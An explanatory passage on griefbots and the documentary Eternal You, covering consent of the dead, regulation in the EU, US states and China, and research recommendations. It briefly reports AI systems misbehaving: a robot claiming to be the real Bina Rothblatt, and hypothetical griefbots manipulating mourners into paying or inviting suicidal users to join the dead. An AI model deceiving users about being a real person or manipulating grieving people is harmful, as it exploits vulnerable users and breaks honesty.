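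Researchers can study grieving young people over time. *Effects and User-Reported Experiences of a Self-Management Mobile Health App* describes a randomised trial of a grief app for adolescents that measured their symptoms for up to a year. A griefbot would need a trial at least as careful, because the interviews with adults are little reassurance about children. The adults knew they were talking to a program, but a small child talking to the Oney family's voicebot may not understand what a program is.

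## What has Block said about consent and regulation, and what rules exist now?

Stephenie Oney's father, Bill, recorded some of the answers for the family's voicebot of him, so he was evidently willing to answer questions for his descendants. But that doesn't show he agreed to the answers software added after his death. The press kit for *Eternal You* raises the question of whether the additions break a taboo, and reports that Bill's sister Patricia objects to the bot. She doesn't want her dead brother to appear to her like an angel, and she thinks people should not play God.

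Patricia's objection would stand even if Bill had signed a contract covering every synthetic sentence, because she still wouldn't want to hear his simulated voice in the family. The dead person's permission is separate from the willingness of the living, and the Oneys may not have had Bill's permission or the whole family's willingness.

### Who speaks for the dead?

Block has said very little about the consent of the dead. When he talks to Wilkinson, Cineuropa and Sloan Science & Film about harm and responsibility, he means harm to users. Riesewieck, not Block, raised the question of who gets to use a dead person's data when speaking to Sloan Science & Film, and he answered that it is mostly the companies that hold the data. According to the press kit's glossary, copying a voice normally requires the owner's permission, but some start-ups synthesise the voices of the dead without it. The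 glossary names no companies, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

In the Berlin interview *Eternal You*, Block described a young man who had consented to an avatar of himself. The man had a rare brain infection, and doctors had given him a few months to live. He had commissioned the avatar to "live on" after him, and the directors filmed with him for months. Then his health stabilised, the avatar became obsolete, and he left the film. Block told this as a story about the difficulties of filming, but it also illustrates why it matters to ask people while they are alive and can still withdraw.

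Some companies ask for consent from the person to be simulated. JURIST's *Ghostbots, the Quest for Digital Immortality and the Law* (2022) points out that HereAfter AI has its customers sign an agreement before they die. Eternime, the start-up whose waiting list so bothered Block, also invited people to sign up for themselves. It handled consent better than Project December, where the customer supplies everything and the dead person has no say.

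One argument for giving the dead this protection, even though nothing a chatbot says can embarrass them, is that living people care about what will happen after their death, which is why they write wills. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression?* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey, who ask whether a griefbot could harm a person's "antemortem persona", meaning the person as they were before death. The article's best example is a hologram of Kim Kardashian's dead father, a birthday present from her then husband Kanye West in 2020. Kardashian loved the hologram, which told her she had married the greatest genius in the world, but her father had no chance to disagree with what it said in his name.

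Political uses are more serious. In 2024 a video showed the dead daughter of the Tamil Tigers' founder urging Tamils to fight for freedom. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, who died in a school shooting in Florida in 2018, had an AI version of him lobby journalists and members of Congress for gun reform. The technology did not exist when he died, as Index on Censorship notes, so he could not have agreed to this, though his parents may well be right about what he would have wanted. Block and Riesewieck describe a related fear in their joint statement in the press kit, where they imagine charismatic artificial personalities entering public debate with nobody answerable for what they say.

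However, a strict consent rule would deny many mourners technology that might help them. People who die suddenly, the group Block has most in mind, are the least likely to have signed anything. Jang's daughter was seven and could not have given meaningful consent, so the rule would have prevented the virtual meeting that Jang says helped her. Legislators could let relatives decide instead, but relatives disagree, as Stephenie and Patricia do, and the one who wants the griefbot is hardly a neutral judge of what the dead person would have accepted.

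### What Block asks of regulators

Block wants rules but is less clear about what they should contain. In his most specific complaint, he told Cineuropa that some very powerful people put their creations on the market "without testing them rigorously enough", which he called dangerous. He did not say what the tests should measure, who should run them, or whether a company would have to withdraw a product that failed. In the same interview he asked for the "right framework" but did not describe it.

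His other statements are even broader. "We have to define where the border is," he told the news agency AFP at Sundance, in a report published by Free Malaysia Today as *AI and death* (2024). In the Guardian that June, he described users forgetting that they are talking to a machine as a problem for regulation. He told The Moveable Fest that he hoped the film would reach politicians and make policymakers reflect on the harm the technology can do. After a screening in San Francisco, The Bold Italic's *From sci-fi to reality* paraphrased him as hoping the film would start conversations about how to regulate such technologies.

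Riesewieck is a little more direct about who should decide. He told Business Doc Europe that "we should not let developers decide what our society wants". But neither director has proposed anything like a bill. In his interviews with Cineuropa, Wilkinson, Sloan Science & Film and The Moveable Fest, Block doesn't ask for a licence, an age limit, a cap on use or a ban.

The Movie Buff complained that the film poses important questions "without providing concrete calls to action" and could at least have taken a stand. Others saw this as deliberate. The Sundance Film Festival said the filmmakers "do not claim to have the answers", and Geek Vibes Nation (2024) called the uncertainty at the end "very much intentional". Riesewieck supports that reading, telling Sloan Science & Film that he and Block always refused to give their opinion early in the research because they wanted to stay curious.

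That is a good defence of the film, since a documentary that argued for a particular law would probably have lost the trust of Rohrer and Harrison, and much of its best material. It is a weaker defence of Block's interviews, because by then the film was finished and he was asking policymakers to act. He could have named a safeguard without harming the film.

The film brought about the kind of expert discussion Block had asked for, although a discussion is still some way from a rule. In September 2024, the media freedom office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and Austria's foreign ministry screened it in Vienna. According to the University of Vienna's *Christiane Wendehorst at the screening of Eternal You* (2024), Wendehorst, a professor there, joined a panel afterwards on ethics, privacy and the integrity of information.

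### A worked-out proposal

A set of actual safeguards has to come from other people. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, the Cambridge researchers Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) make recommendations to companies that simulate the dead. They first separate three roles. The "data donor" is the person whose messages and recordings go into the simulation. The "data recipient" holds that material after the death, and the "service interactant" is the person meant to talk to the simulation.

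They work through invented but plausible products. One, MaNana, simulates dead grandmothers. Bianca, who is 35, moved abroad for work and kept in touch with her grandmother Laura through calls, texts and voice messages. Laura has been dead for seven years, and Bianca misses her but is no longer grieving when she sees an advertisement for the service. She already has everything it needs on her phone. Bianca is both recipient and interactant, and Laura, the donor, has no part in the decision. A rule written only for the newly bereaved would not cover customers like Bianca.

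Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that companies obtain consent from both donor and interactant, make it meaningfully clear to users what they are dealing with, admit only adults, and develop sensitive procedures for retiring a simulation. Mutual consent is the most original of these recommendations. For the Oneys, it would mean asking Bill to consent to the synthetic answers and letting Patricia avoid the bot entirely. The age limit would affect the family more, because Stephenie wanted the voicebot for her great-grandchildren, who would have to wait until they were adults to use it.

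A retirement procedure would address Block's fear of a "second death" when a service ends. But he did not propose any of these safeguards, and he might not accept them all. Requiring the donor's consent would close Project December to most of its current customers, including people whose longing he has come to respect.

The recommendations would also do little to address his complaint about testing. A 2022 proposal by Lindemann, which Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska discuss, comes closer. She suggested regulating griefbots as medical devices to protect users' wellbeing, which would require makers to produce evidence of safety before selling them. But device law usually depends on the purpose the maker declares. In the European Union, a griefbot sold to treat prolonged grief is a medical product, but a company that promises only conversations with a dead parent can say its product isn't medical.

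Project December, which originally used OpenAI's GPT-3 model, has already run into a supplier's rule about consent. OpenAI's policy in 2023 required a chatbot that simulated another person, except for historical public figures, to have that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody", so a company could use the label without getting consent. OpenAI had reportedly cut off Project December in 2021 for not following its safety guidelines. The service suspended operations for a time, then returned with its own technology. A supplier can act faster than a parliament, but its rules bind a company only while the company needs that supplier.

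### Europe: a notice for the living, little for the dead

In Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones*, Nowaczyk-Basińska said that users had no protective mechanisms. By autumn 2025, South Korea had passed a general AI law and several American states had passed narrower ones, so Index on Censorship oversimplified when it wrote that autumn that only the EU and China had explicit AI legislation. No law discussed here was written for griefbots, so a seller has to work out which general rules apply.

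The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing Block's worry about forgetting. Article 50 requires the provider of a system that talks to people to make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. A griefbot seller therefore needs a clear notice. The press kit quotes Rohrer as saying that it isn't his job to keep reminding people that the simulation is an illusion, a position he would have to give up in part.

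But he wouldn't have to give up much. A company that charges customers to talk to somebody they know is dead could argue that it doesn't need to give notice because the use of AI is obvious. If it must give notice, it has to do so by the first interaction at the latest, and Article 50 doesn't require it to repeat the notice. Users who forget they are talking to an AI do so later, in the middle of a conversation. The software may also contradict the notice. AFP's Sundance report says that Bina48, a robot version of Bina Rothblatt, told an interviewer after an upgrade with ChatGPT, "Yes, I am the real Bina Rothblatt."

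Disclosure would not have helped Christi Angel either, though testing might have. The AI Act requires checks before release for uses it classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants, but griefbots as a category are not among them.

The Act also bans providers from using deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, and from exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It doesn't list grief among these weaknesses. The ban on deceptive techniques might cover Öhman's imagined child who begs a parent to pay, if a regulator could prove the harm. An ordinary subscription that a mourner can't bring herself to cancel would almost certainly be legal.

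The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to the personal data of dead people. Member states can make their own rules, which vary. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death, and France lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data. Elsewhere, a company may not need consent under data protection law to train a bot on a dead woman's letters, though copyright or rights in her name and image could still restrict it.

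The GDPR does protect the living people who appear in the same material. A message thread between a mother and her son contains his words too, and may mention his sister's illness or a neighbour's divorce. The seller needs a legal basis to use all of this and to store what the mourner types into the bot. So Patricia could object to the use of her own data in a family archive, but could not use the GDPR to stop a company from copying her brother's voice.

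### American states: crisis plans and famous voices

New York and California passed two of the first American laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both cover systems that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user over time. That description fits a YOV versona well, but it fits Project December less clearly because customers there buy a limited conversation.

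A griefbot seller covered by these laws must have a plan for users who express thoughts of suicide and must refer them to crisis services. This matters more for griefbots than for most chatbots because a mourner may say she wants to be with her husband again, and a program speaking in his voice could invite her to join him. Nobody in the film reports such a reply, but the "in hell" reply makes it plausible. Neither law was written with grief in mind, and a reply that only terrifies the user would not trigger the plan.

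New York also requires companies to tell users at the start that they are not talking to a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. This goes further than the EU's rule and better accounts for users forgetting. But three hours is a long time. A reminder might have reached Joshua Barbeau during his longest nights with the simulated Jessica, but Angel's short exchange would have ended well before one was due. California requires the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows to be minors. It doesn't bar children altogether, as Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would.

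Separate state laws cover digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a person's voice or likeness. California's law lets the heirs of a "deceased personality" take legal action over unauthorised replicas in films and sound recordings. The term covers people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, such as actors and singers, so it excludes most private individuals. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is broader. It gives everyone a property right in their own voice, which passes to their heirs, and it can also apply to companies whose tools are mainly for making unauthorised copies.

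The practical step for a griefbot seller in Tennessee is to get the heirs' permission. This settles who can sue but leaves open what the dead person wanted, and in many families the heir who gives permission will also be the customer.

### China: rules that reach the relationship itself

China already had some rules on voice cloning and the data of the dead. Its 2023 provisions on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-made media, require providers of face and voice editing to have their users obtain the separate consent of the person whose features they edit. A dead person can't consent, and the provisions don't specify who should do so instead. The Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives view, copy, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate purposes, unless the person arranged otherwise while alive. The Civil Code lets a spouse, child or parent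 sue over misuse of the dead person's name, image or reputation. Under that rule, a sister in Patricia's position could not sue while her brother had a living child.

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Beyond disclosure, a provider would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, make it easy to leave, watch for signs of dependence, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. It would also have to give notice before taking a service offline, so mourners using it would not lose it without warning.

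The draft also barred providers from simulating the relatives of elderly users. A company could therefore sell a griefbot of a dead man to his 40-year-old daughter but not to his elderly widow. The widow may be lonelier and easier to defraud, but she may also be the person who would get the most comfort from it. Block told AFP that somebody had to define limits of this kind. The draft based this one on the mourner's age, regardless of whether the dead man had agreed. Sellers must follow the final measures, whose wording may differ from the draft.
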